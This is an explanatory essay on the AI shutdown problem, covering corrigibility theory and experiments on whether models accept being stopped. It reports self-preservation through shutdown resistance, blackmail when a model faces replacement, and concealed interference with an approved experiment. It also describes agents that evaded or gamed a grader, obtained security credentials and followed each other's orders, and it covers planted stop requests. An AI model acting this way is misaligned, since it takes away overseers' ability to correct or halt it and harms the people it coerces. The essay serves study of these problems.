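Suppose an agent has a single task and counts success as 1 and failure as 0. If it keeps running, it succeeds with probability 0.9. There is a 0.3 chance that somebody will switch it off before it finishes, in which case it fails. The agent can leave the switch alone or disable it. Disabling it lowers the agent's expected score by *c*, for example because it takes time away from the task.

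- Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.
- Disabling it is worth 0.9 − *c*.

So disabling the switch is the better choice whenever it costs less than 0.27.

In this calculation, the agent values survival only as a means to finishing its task. It would rather finish the task and shut down for good than run forever without finishing. Avoiding shutdown is an intermediate goal, of the kind that instrumental convergence predicts. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" in reply to people who thought an AI would resist shutdown only if somebody programmed it to preserve itself. An agent can therefore pursue exactly the goal people gave it, even one as harmless as making a drink, and still have a reason to keep them from stopping it.

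This reason to resist gets weaker as the agent's chance of success falls. The 0.27 is the chance of success multiplied by the chance of shutdown, so an agent that expects to fail loses almost nothing by stopping. In July, an agent agreed to end its own run, but it thought its prospects might already be close to nothing, so its agreement is little evidence of how agents that expect to succeed would behave.

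An agent may also have other goals that count against disabling the switch. If the agent in the example cares about doing what people ask, and counts defying them as a loss of 0.3, it will leave the switch alone even when disabling it has no other downside. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the case for shutdown avoidance therefore depends on assumptions about what else agents value, and how much. He considers agents whose actions would cause human extinction or a similar disaster, which would also ruin many of the goals an agent might have. That part of his objection applies less to smaller harms, since breaking into a company doesn't ruin a hacking agent's goal.

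### Corrigibility and utility indifference

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) tries to describe an agent that would have no such reason to resist. The paper defines a corrigible agent as one that at least tolerates people's attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. Such an agent also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it preserves people's ability to correct it even as it changes itself or creates new agents.

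"Corrigibility" argues against simply adding penalties for bad behavior to the agent's goal. If an agent gains by misleading its programmers but is penalized for "deception", it has a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. The paper compares adding such penalties to installing a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread, when engineers should fix the heating coil.

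To make the problem manageable, they consider only a shutdown button. The agent's goal should meet five requirements:

1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down when somebody presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent that.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or get somebody else to press it.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
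5. Otherwise, it has the agent pursue its ordinary goal.

One obvious fix is to reward the agent for shutting down on command. In the example above, a reward of 0.5 is too low, because the agent still gains by disabling the switch if doing so takes less than 0.12 off its reward. A reward of 2 is too high, because shutdown is then worth more than success, and the agent might do harm on purpose to frighten people into pressing the button. A reward of 0.9 makes shutting down worth as much as continuing, but only until the agent's prospects change. If they improve, it would again lose by stopping.

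The reward therefore has to keep adjusting. The idea comes from *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which gives the example of a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A very intelligent AI could take control of the explosives or the person, but an AI that was indifferent to the explosion would have no reason to.

In Soares and colleagues' version, U_N measures how well the agent does at its ordinary goal and U_S how well it shuts down. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives U_N. If somebody does, it receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its earlier action *a*:

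f(*a*) = E[U_N | no press; *a*] − E[U_S | press; *a*]

E stands for the agent's expected value. The correction adds what the agent would have expected to gain by continuing and subtracts what it expects to gain from shutting down, so both cases have the same expected value. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and that it won't accept any loss on its ordinary goal to make a press more or less likely.

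But the proposal fails their fourth requirement. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines stop when somebody presses the button would take slightly more work. The agent won't do that work, however dangerous the machines would be after a shutdown, because the correction makes up for whatever it loses when the button is pressed. The same problem would arise with a script like the one an agent left on Hugging Face's servers in July, which kept fetching new commands.

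It also fails the second and third requirements, because until someone presses the button, the agent acts as if nobody ever will. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so that just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. Likewise, it would remove an arm that pressed the button after heads. A more capable agent might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever its luck was bad, so that people would shut it down.

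Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem, but saw no easy solution for the machinery. They were also unsure how much work an agent should put into keeping itself stoppable. If it had to do so at all costs, it might spend its time repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, added up over time, can meet all five requirements in every world of a certain class. In these worlds, the agent can, among other things, switch itself off or permanently replace its reward with a much higher one. The proof does not rule out designs that keep several rewards separate. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify an existing goal to meet every requirement except the fourth, which an extension addresses. The two results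 may be compatible, since they rest on different assumptions about the agent and its world.

*Corrigibility Transformation* discusses two more requirements, from a 2023 paper by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt: the agent should keep people informed enough to know when to ask for a shutdown, and the shutdown should do no harm. *Corrigibility Transformation* leaves both for the agent's original goal to cover. The first requirement would have mattered in July, when nobody at OpenAI knew there was a reason to stop the agents.

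### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take another approach, and give the agent a reason to keep the switch working. Their robot wants whatever is best for a particular person, but isn't sure what that is. It has a plan that is worth U to her, where U may be negative, and it has three options:

- It can carry out the plan without asking, which is worth E[U].
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
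- It can defer, meaning that it proposes the plan and lets her either allow it or switch the robot off.

A person who knows her own interests will allow the plan if U is positive and stop it if U is negative. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, deferring is at least as good as the other two options. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better.

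For example, suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.8 chance that its plan is worth +10 to her and a 0.2 chance that it is worth −5.

| The robot's choice | Result if the plan is good (0.8) | Result if the plan is bad (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −5 | 7 |
| Defer to the person | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot gains 1 on average by deferring, because in a fifth of cases she prevents a loss of 5. Her pressing the switch is evidence to the robot that the plan was bad for her. If a random event such as lightning might turn it off instead, the robot would learn nothing about her wishes and would have no reason to let itself be turned off.

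People make mistakes, however. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 5 × *e* = 8 − 9*e*

Once *e* is above one in nine, this is less than 7, and the robot serves her better by ignoring the switch. That may sometimes be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that underestimates people's judgement will also override them for what it takes to be their own good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own model of human error gives the robot more reason to defer, because the person mostly makes mistakes when little is at stake.

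The result also depends on the robot's uncertainty. If it is sure that the plan is good, it gains nothing by deferring and loses something if she makes a mistake. Designers can't solve this by making it as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what she wants is useless to her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff, in which too much certainty keeps the robot from letting an irrational person switch it off and too much uncertainty makes it inefficient.

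If the robot can disable the switch and learn the plan's value by itself before deciding, it also gets 8, which is more than it gets by deferring to somebody who sometimes makes mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that private information can give even a helpful agent a reason to avoid shutdown. For instance, the agent may have seen a test result showing that its plan is safe, while the person watching hasn't seen the result and would stop the agent.

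### Carey's objection

In the off-switch game, the robot is uncertain about the right things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen if it isn't. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the more general theory behind the game, in which a robot learns what a person values by observing her.)

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which. But one robot in ten has a programmer's sign error that makes it believe the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. The faulty robot is still uncertain and still learns from what the person tells it. But both values are higher than the 1 from the safe option and the 0 from shutting down, so it takes the risky option and ignores any order to stop. The person then loses 50 in one case out of 20,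 an average loss of 2.5, and the other cases can't make up for it because none is worth more than 2.

Two years earlier, Soares and colleagues had given a more concrete example of an agent that has to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. The agent might try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain only about what produces satisfaction, while its programmers' mistake was making satisfaction the goal.

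A shutdown button should work when everything else has gone wrong, as it has here. Carey shows that the person can benefit if the programmers force the robot to obey a shutdown order whatever it calculates. The person recommends the safe option and orders any robot that ignores the recommendation to shut down, for an average gain of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works, the losses return.

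Carey therefore recommends a small, separate module that detects shutdown commands and overrides the rest of the system. Its code should be simple enough for engineers to verify, and the system should have no incentive to remove the module, and ideally a slight incentive to keep it. OpenClaw's list of stop phrases works something like this override, but doesn't give the model a reason to leave it alone.

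### Learning from interruptions

During training, an agent can also learn to avoid being interrupted. Suppose people pick up a cleaning robot whenever it gets near the stairs. If the robot judges each action by how much cleaning followed, it will learn to avoid the hallway by the stairs. It might also learn to go there only when nobody is around.

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy called safe interruptibility. They treat an interruption as a temporary, forced change in the agent's behavior, and look for learning methods that interruptions don't distort. One is Q-learning, which estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the value of the *best* action available next, even if the agent then does something else. If someone picks up a cleaning robot, the estimate is still based on the robot continuing to clean as well as it could. *AGI Safety Literature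 Review* explains that such agents in effect ignore the possibility that people will later change the agents' behavior.

This method works only if people interrupt the agent rarely enough for it to learn its task. We also can't use it to predict what an agent will do if it understands that it has an off switch and can plan around it. According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, the method requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signal. An AI agent working on a computer can often read about both.

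### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley looked for the weakest assumptions under which an agent would interfere with its shutdown button. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed.

The first concerns an agent that has consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead, wants better chances of better outcomes, and has no preference about tampering with the button in itself. If such an agent prefers any outcome in which the button stays unpressed to the corresponding outcome in which somebody presses it, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it prefers the opposite, it will try to cause the button to be pressed.

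The agent could avoid both by having no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows that this is unlikely for a useful agent. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in each run. Among runs of the same length, it prefers those in which it discovers more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a short run with four facts to that long run. Each short run can therefore be tied with at most one long run, so the agent can be indifferent about at most six pairs and has a preference about at least 30.

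The third theorem concerns patience. A useful agent should sometimes accept less now to get more later, for example by giving up 50 facts at the first step to discover 101 at the second. But Thornley shows that such an agent would also give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown at the second. More patient agents will sacrifice more to control the shutdown button.

Thorstad objects that the first theorem covers an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the ground than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to shut down. The request is a sign that continuing may be dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has another reason to comply.

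Thornley accepts that developers can train agents to avoid interfering with the button, but doubts that anyone could be confident of the result. An agent trained never to block the button might still build a decoy, talk people out of pressing the real one, or make a copy of itself that ignores the button. Or it might be averse to tampering, but not enough to pass up an unusually good opportunity.

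Thorstad replies that his dog doesn't always do what he wants, but it won't eat him. An agent likewise needn't be perfectly obedient to stop when people urgently warn it of a catastrophe. That is plausible for catastrophes, but when less is at stake, a general awareness of people's wishes may do little to restrain an agent. Many of the July agents acknowledged the limit in their instructions and then broke it.

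Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár have tried to work out which preferences training is likely to produce. They assume that training determines an agent's goal only for the situations it has encountered, and that every goal consistent with its training is equally likely. In a new situation where one action leads to shutdown and many others don't, most of these goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because people and models learn general lessons. For example, someone who has learned not to steal won't consider stealing an albino snake the first time they see one unattended. Experiments would have to test whether models have learned equally general lessons about shutdown.

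### Agents that ignore how long they will run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving up the assumption that an agent can compare any two outcomes, and training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. (POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories".) Such an agent prefers a long run with ten facts to a long run with nine, but has no preference between either of them and any short run.

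This differs from indifference. If someone is indifferent between two jobs, an extra pound a week in one of them settles the choice, but if the jobs are too different to compare, it doesn't. The second theorem relies on small improvements settling the choice, so it doesn't apply to these agents.

Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent then maximises its expected success while ignoring how likely each run length is. Suppose disabling the switch takes as much effort as finding one fact and raises the chance of a long run from 0.5 to 0.9.

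| The agent's choice | Facts found in a short run | Facts found in a long run | Chance of a long run | Average number of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 4 | 10 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Disable the switch | 3 | 9 | 0.9 | 8.4 |

An ordinary agent disables the switch because doing so gets it more facts on average. A POST agent compares short runs only with other short runs, and long runs only with other long runs. In both comparisons, disabling the switch would leave it with one fewer fact, so it leaves the switch alone.

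In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) introduce a way to train for this. Their reward function penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so it learns to choose the length at random. They tested it in small grid worlds where an agent collects coins and can press a button that extends the game. According to Thorstad, the trained agents chose almost evenly between the available lengths and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

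Thorstad thinks this makes the agents much less useful. If the short game offers one coin and the long game a thousand, an agent that is fully neutral between lengths will still choose the short game half the time. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure of usefulness misses this, because it compares an agent only with others that ran for the same length of time. An agent like this presumably wouldn't go to any trouble to recharge its own battery, which could be a serious drawback in a robot that has to work all day.

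*Corrigibility Transformation* raises a different objection, that an agent ignoring the odds acts as if it were certain to survive a shutdown command, even when the chance is tiny. If the command has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the agent might spend its last moments preparing to continue, when it should be bringing its work to a safe stop.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines Thornley's idea with the off-switch game. Its agent tries to satisfy a person's preferences without fully knowing them, and it can block or cause its own shutdown. "Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of one kind of value can make up for a loss of another. If obeying a shutdown command had this priority over everything else, the agent in the first example would never disable its switch, whatever it stood to gain. Developers would still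 have to train the priority into a real model.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose making shutdown the agent's goal. If such an agent escaped human control and reached its own off button, it would shut itself down, and people would learn from this that it had become capable of escaping. But while it can't reach the button, it has a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down, as Soares and colleagues pointed out, and threatening them might be effective. Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem less serious than it sounds.

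### Narrow and short tasks

An agent has an incentive to avoid shutdown if being switched off would stop it from completing its task, even when the task is as narrow as fetching coffee. That incentive ends once the task is complete, which is a reason to prefer tasks with a clear end point over open-ended ones such as making as much money as possible.

Shortening the task does more to reduce the agent's incentive to disable its off switch. Suppose there is a 1% chance each hour that somebody will switch the agent off, and the agent has a 0.9 chance of success if left running. In a one-hour task, disabling the switch raises its chance of success by only 0.009. In a 36-hour task, the increase is about 0.27, as in the first example. But these figures assume that the agent doesn't know when a shutdown is coming. If it sees somebody reaching for the switch, disabling the switch raises its chance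 of success by almost the full 0.9, however short the task.

Developers can also train agents to care less about later rewards. Thornley considers this promising, but an impatient agent is less useful, and even a slightly patient one will sometimes give up some reward to influence the shutdown button. The approach therefore depends on whether people can make the agent lose more by tampering than it would gain. A time limit helps only if the agent has adopted it as part of its goal.

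### Accepting shutdown and being unable to prevent it

An agent may stop when people tell it to because it has no reason to resist, or because it has no way to. Thornley gives MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as an example of an agent that has no way to resist. MuZero doesn't know that people can turn it off and couldn't stop them if it did, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. If an agent can disable its own off switch, whether it shuts down also depends on the agent's preferences.

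An agent might accept being stopped only because it can't resist. Soares and colleagues think it "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". Any improvement in its abilities, or any flaw in the barriers around it, might let it succeed. It might also cooperate until it was strong enough to avoid correction, so a long record of obedient shutdowns wouldn't rule out later resistance.

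People who say that the July agents could be switched off may mean only that the agents were too weak to prevent it. A post about *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes today's agents as too weak for their resistance to be an immediate threat. In July, agents obtained credentials for the sensors OpenAI uses to monitor its own security, which gives some reason to doubt that agents will stay this weak. No one has shown that the agents used these credentials to avoid a shutdown.

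To tell whether an agent accepts being shut down or is just unable to prevent it, researchers need to observe an agent that knows a shutdown is coming, has an easy way to prevent it, and still has a good chance of finishing its task. The July runs rarely, if ever, met all three conditions. The agents that expected another wave of system resets hurried to act before it arrived and didn't try to prevent it, but they may have had no way to do so.

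## How models behave when they are told to stop

In 2025, Palisade Research tested whether models would let themselves be shut down in the middle of a task. Each model worked through a short list of easy maths problems on a computer, typing a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it saw a notice that the next time it gave this command, the computer would shut down. The model could give the command and leave its task unfinished, or it could interfere with the shutdown and carry on. Palisade counted a run as resistance only if the interference worked.

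In Palisade's first experiments, OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, while xAI's Grok 3 and two of Anthropic's Claude models never did. Palisade then ran a larger study of 13 models, with 1,000 runs per condition. When the prompt gave no instruction about shutdown, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95% of runs, as Thorstad reports. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the prompt made clear that it should comply even if it had not finished, but in only 2% when the prompt also said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

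The models also resisted shutdown more often when Palisade put the instruction to allow it in the "system prompt", which holds a developer's standing rules. With the instruction there, OpenAI's smaller o4-mini resisted in 23.4% of runs. Palisade could not explain why the models resisted more, given that OpenAI trains its models to put the system prompt above a user's requests.

### What the instructions left unclear

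Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replied that the models were confused about priorities, because the same user had told them to finish the problems and to let themselves be shut down without saying which came first. They built their own version of the test and scored it more strictly, failing a model if it did anything other than immediately ask for the next problem. By that measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs with no instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when the prompt told it in advance to allow shutdown.

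They then told the model that shutdown took precedence over everything else, and that it should comply by continuing to ask for problems. It complied in all 1,000 runs, and did so again when they added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each.

All three models always complied when the shutdown notice arrived after they had submitted their answers. In 89% of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its written reasoning included speculation that the notice might be the real puzzle to solve.

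In a one-week project for BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, a participant repeated the Palisade and DeepMind experiments on o4-mini, with 100 runs each. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of runs with Palisade's wording and in none with DeepMind's. The 15% is lower than the 23.4% Palisade found, by somewhat more than chance would usually explain, but the resistance did recur.

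Palisade replied that it had never claimed the models wanted to survive, and agreed that they were largely trying to finish their tasks. But Futurism reports that Palisade had found clearer wording "often does not eliminate" resistance. Palisade also pointed out that models in real use will often face conflicting instructions.

The two sides therefore agree on the main cause of the resistance but disagree about how reassuring it is. Their explanation fits the theory of shutdown incentives, in which an agent that has finished its task loses nothing by stopping. It also means that a goal as harmless as a maths quiz can lead a model to keep itself running. A few sentences in the prompt removed nearly all of the resistance, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda wrote those sentences after reading how the model had gone wrong, and they don't claim that the same wording would work elsewhere. A developer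 who gives an agent a task lasting several days has to find the right wording before anything has gone wrong.

Thorstad thinks the study provides little evidence about catastrophes because the models weren't doing anything harmful, the study used a single task, most of the remaining resistance came from one model in 13, and clearer instructions removed it. The point about one model fits the results when the instruction was in the user's message, but o4-mini's 23.4% shows that Grok 4 was not the only exception. The point about harm is fair, because a model that ignores a shutdown during a quiz might still obey one if somebody told it that lives were at risk.

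A model that complies in all 1,000 test runs could still resist about 0.3% of the time. At that rate, about 30 out of 10,000 agents would resist. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July.

### Newer models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models using recordings of agents working on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work), and recordings of real developers using a coding agent. The researchers cut each recording off at ten points, inserted one of six requests to stop, and recorded what each model did next. They used 50 tasks from each benchmark and 50 developer sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests. The requests included "Stop now, please" and a notice that the work had used 95% of its budget and had to end.

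An agent should ignore some stop requests, because an outsider can hide one in a file the agent reads. Biyani and colleagues therefore let the models check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. With this check, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developers' sessions.

They also ran the benchmark tests without the check. In another experiment, they planted a stop request in data that an agent would read during a Terminal-Bench task. The right response was to carry on with the task. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results.

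| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Wrongly stopped for a planted request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

A model that always stops when told to may be easy to fool. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored its operator's requests to stop, but it also stopped for most of the planted requests, so an attacker could halt it by leaving a note in a spreadsheet. Qwen never stopped for a planted request, but without the check it ignored nearly half of its operator's requests.

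The models' stated reasons also varied. On Terminal-Bench, the model remarked that the request looked suspicious in 38.6% of failures. Most of these failures were Qwen's, and the model used the signature check in few of them. In another 22%, the model put the task first. In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender can't explain most of those failures. In one benchmark test, Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine and then asked for a delay because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". In another test, it took the budget warning as a reason to hurry.

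Some failures were probably mistakes. In 18.5% of the failures from the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. More often, the model gave no sign that it was disobeying. In 77% of the failures from runs without a signature check, the model neither stopped nor formally refused or postponed. It usually kept working, so an operator who waited for a refusal would miss these failures.

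Palisade's rates of 88 to 95% therefore don't show how often current models ignore an order to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to stop in at most 3.7% of tests in any of these settings, and Grok 4.6 in at most 7.3%. But the improvement is smaller than it looks, because Palisade's highest rates came from runs in which it told the models about the shutdown but didn't instruct them to accept it. When Palisade added that instruction to the user's message, GPT-5's rate was already 0% and o3's was 2%. Grok 4's was still 72%, so xAI's progress looks much larger, but the tests are too different to measure it.

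Biyani and colleagues' tests contained no shutdown mechanism, so their results don't replace Palisade's on whether a model would interfere with its own shutdown. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Palisade's test on models of this generation.

GPT-5.6 Sol also ran some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a model that obeys nearly every order to stop can still take part in an attack before anyone tells it to stop.

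### Threats of replacement

In the tests described so far, the shutdown interrupts a task, but in Anthropic's 2025 tests the model was threatened with replacement. Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company, where it read emails revealing that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. In most runs it threatened to reveal the affair, according to Fortune (2025), and Notebookcheck's *Anthropic’s Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail* gives the rate as 84%.

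Later that year, Anthropic tried similar scenarios on models from several companies and tested two possible triggers separately: a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new plans, and the prospect of being replaced. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and had read that their successor would share their goals, which an unfinished task can't easily explain. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a wish to continue, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and distrust of what the emails said.

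The usual objection is that these scenarios are contrived. Fortune reports that Anthropic designed the first one to leave the model only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. According to the safety report, the model "generally prefers" ethical ways of preserving itself. The 84% blackmail rate was measured when the model had only those two options, so it is weak evidence of how often the same model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office, where it could object openly or appeal to somebody else.

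A model might also recognise a story with a secret affair and a deadline as fiction, and play the villain because that seems to fit the plot. Anthropic found some evidence against this, since models blackmailed more often when they wrote that the situation was real than when they wrote that it was a test. But a model's written reasoning may not accurately show what it has recognised.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. The 84% should therefore be read as a result for one 2025 model. But better scores on a famous test are weaker evidence than better scores on a new one, because later models may have been trained on descriptions of the famous test.

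Lynch and colleagues searched for new failures in newer models, again in fictional settings. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a research project whose leaders had approved an experiment it objected to. It interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11 of them. These numbers exaggerate how common such interference is, because Lynch and colleagues had adjusted the scenario while trying it on this model. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, the same model obeyed almost every order to stop. A model's obedience to stop orders may therefore be weak evidence that it will accept a decision it disagrees with.

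In another reported run, a GPT-5.5 agent working on the laptop of a fictional company founder found evidence that he was misleading his investors. He told it to stop taking actions, but it later warned the investors. Many people would approve of the warning, which makes this a difficult case for anyone who wants agents to obey every order to stop. But an agent that disobeys an order to stop for a good reason may also do so when it has the facts wrong.

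### Agents that gave up their own runs

No person told the July agents to stop during the attack, so the incident offers only indirect evidence. Some of the agents ended or risked their own runs to help others cheat. Wijk and colleagues describe how a coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to take part in risky experiments. One agent volunteered for a test that might crash it permanently and said it would report back, but it never did, and its record ends just after the experiment. Over the next ten minutes, other agents expressed concern and began warning one another not to repeat the test. Another agent got permission to proceed only if it would accept "permadeath", and went ahead.

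These agents seem to have valued the task, or the group's project, more than their own continuation. An agent that valued its own survival above everything would have refused. But many of the volunteers already expected to fail, so this is weak evidence about agents in general. It is also unclear what the end of a run means to a model, since the weights remain on disk and other copies keep running.

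Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at two Californian universities gave seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a task that would lead to another model being shut down, and that all seven acted to preserve that model. This looks like the opposite of what happened in July, when agents pressed one another to end their runs, in one case with the message "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW". A general drive to keep AI systems running would explain the university experiment but not the July messages. The models may treat the loss of another model differently from the end of a single run, or their behavior may depend mainly on what the situation seems to require.

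The July volunteers gave up their runs at the request of other agents, who had no authority over them. They did so to advance a scheme for deceiving the grader, and OpenAI would have forbidden that scheme. This was not corrigibility, because the volunteers weren't accepting correction from people, and it gave people no more control.

Agents also sometimes obeyed one another's orders to wait. One noted that many others were ignoring a "hold" and decided to obey it anyway. Agents that follow one another's orders but not the instructions they were given may be harder to control than stubborn ones, because anyone who posts a convincing message can direct them. Testing whether the volunteers were corrigible would have required someone at OpenAI to order them to stop when stopping would have ended the group's project.

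### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave differently if it suspects that researchers are watching. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that each recording came from a test. After the request to stop, the recordings from the two benchmarks scored about 0.95 and 0.98. The developers' sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 they gave recordings of real use. The models failed to stop in the developers' sessions about as rarely as on the benchmarks, so there is no sign that they obeyed only when the test was obvious. But the models under test may notice different clues than the two judges did.

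Reading a model's reasoning for signs of suspicion isn't enough either. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model of that name can often tell a test from real use without saying so. Suspicion may also make a model behave better because it expects to be judged, or resist because, like Gemini in the maths test, it takes the shutdown for a puzzle. Researchers therefore can't correct for suspicion by assuming that the true rate of resistance is always higher than the measured rate.

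It is also hard to predict how more capable models will behave. In Palisade's study, the most capable models resisted most often, but newer models from the same companies usually obey a clear request. Models can evidently become more capable without resisting more, at least while they are trained not to resist.

Biyani and colleagues tested only how a model responds after it receives a request to stop. They point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would score as fully compliant. Their models were also pursuing goals from the prompt, so the results don't show what a model would do to pursue a goal it had picked up in training. All the tasks involved software, and the model gave only a few responses after the request, whereas some of the July agents worked for days. Biyani and colleagues suggest that future tests let agents influence whether anyone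 sends the request, for example by putting the shutdown mechanism within their reach, as Palisade did.

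## How developers and evaluators separate capability from control

The risk from an agent depends on at least four properties, and each can change while the others stay the same, so knowing that a model obeys orders to stop isn't enough to tell whether it is safe to release. Suppose a hospital has an agent remove duplicate patient records, and the database blocks it from changing some of them.

| Property | Meaning | A change that raises the risk by itself |
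|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the agent can do when it tries | A newer model can exploit a flaw in the database software, where the older one would have tried and failed |
| Propensity | How often the agent does something harmful or forbidden when it has the chance | After more training, the agent looks for a way round the block more often |
| Permission | What people have allowed the agent to do | The hospital lets the agent delete records without asking, so its honest mistakes now destroy data |
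| Oversight | Who can see what the agent is doing and stop it | Staff read the agent's log once a week instead of once an hour, so mistakes continue for longer |

The hospital sets the goal in all four cases, so knowing who set an agent's goal tells us little about how dangerous it is.

Agents can also have access to systems that they have no permission to attack. In the hacking tests that led to 19 unsanctioned actions, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents live internet access to download tools. According to OpenAI, AISI authorised them to attack only simulated networks and listed several systems as out of scope in its prompt. Two of the 19 actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models.

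### OpenAI's capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts models by what they can do. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

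- It can find zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

Both conditions concern only a model's ability, so a model that never attacked anything without permission could still be Critical.

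In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to reach that level. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High or lower.

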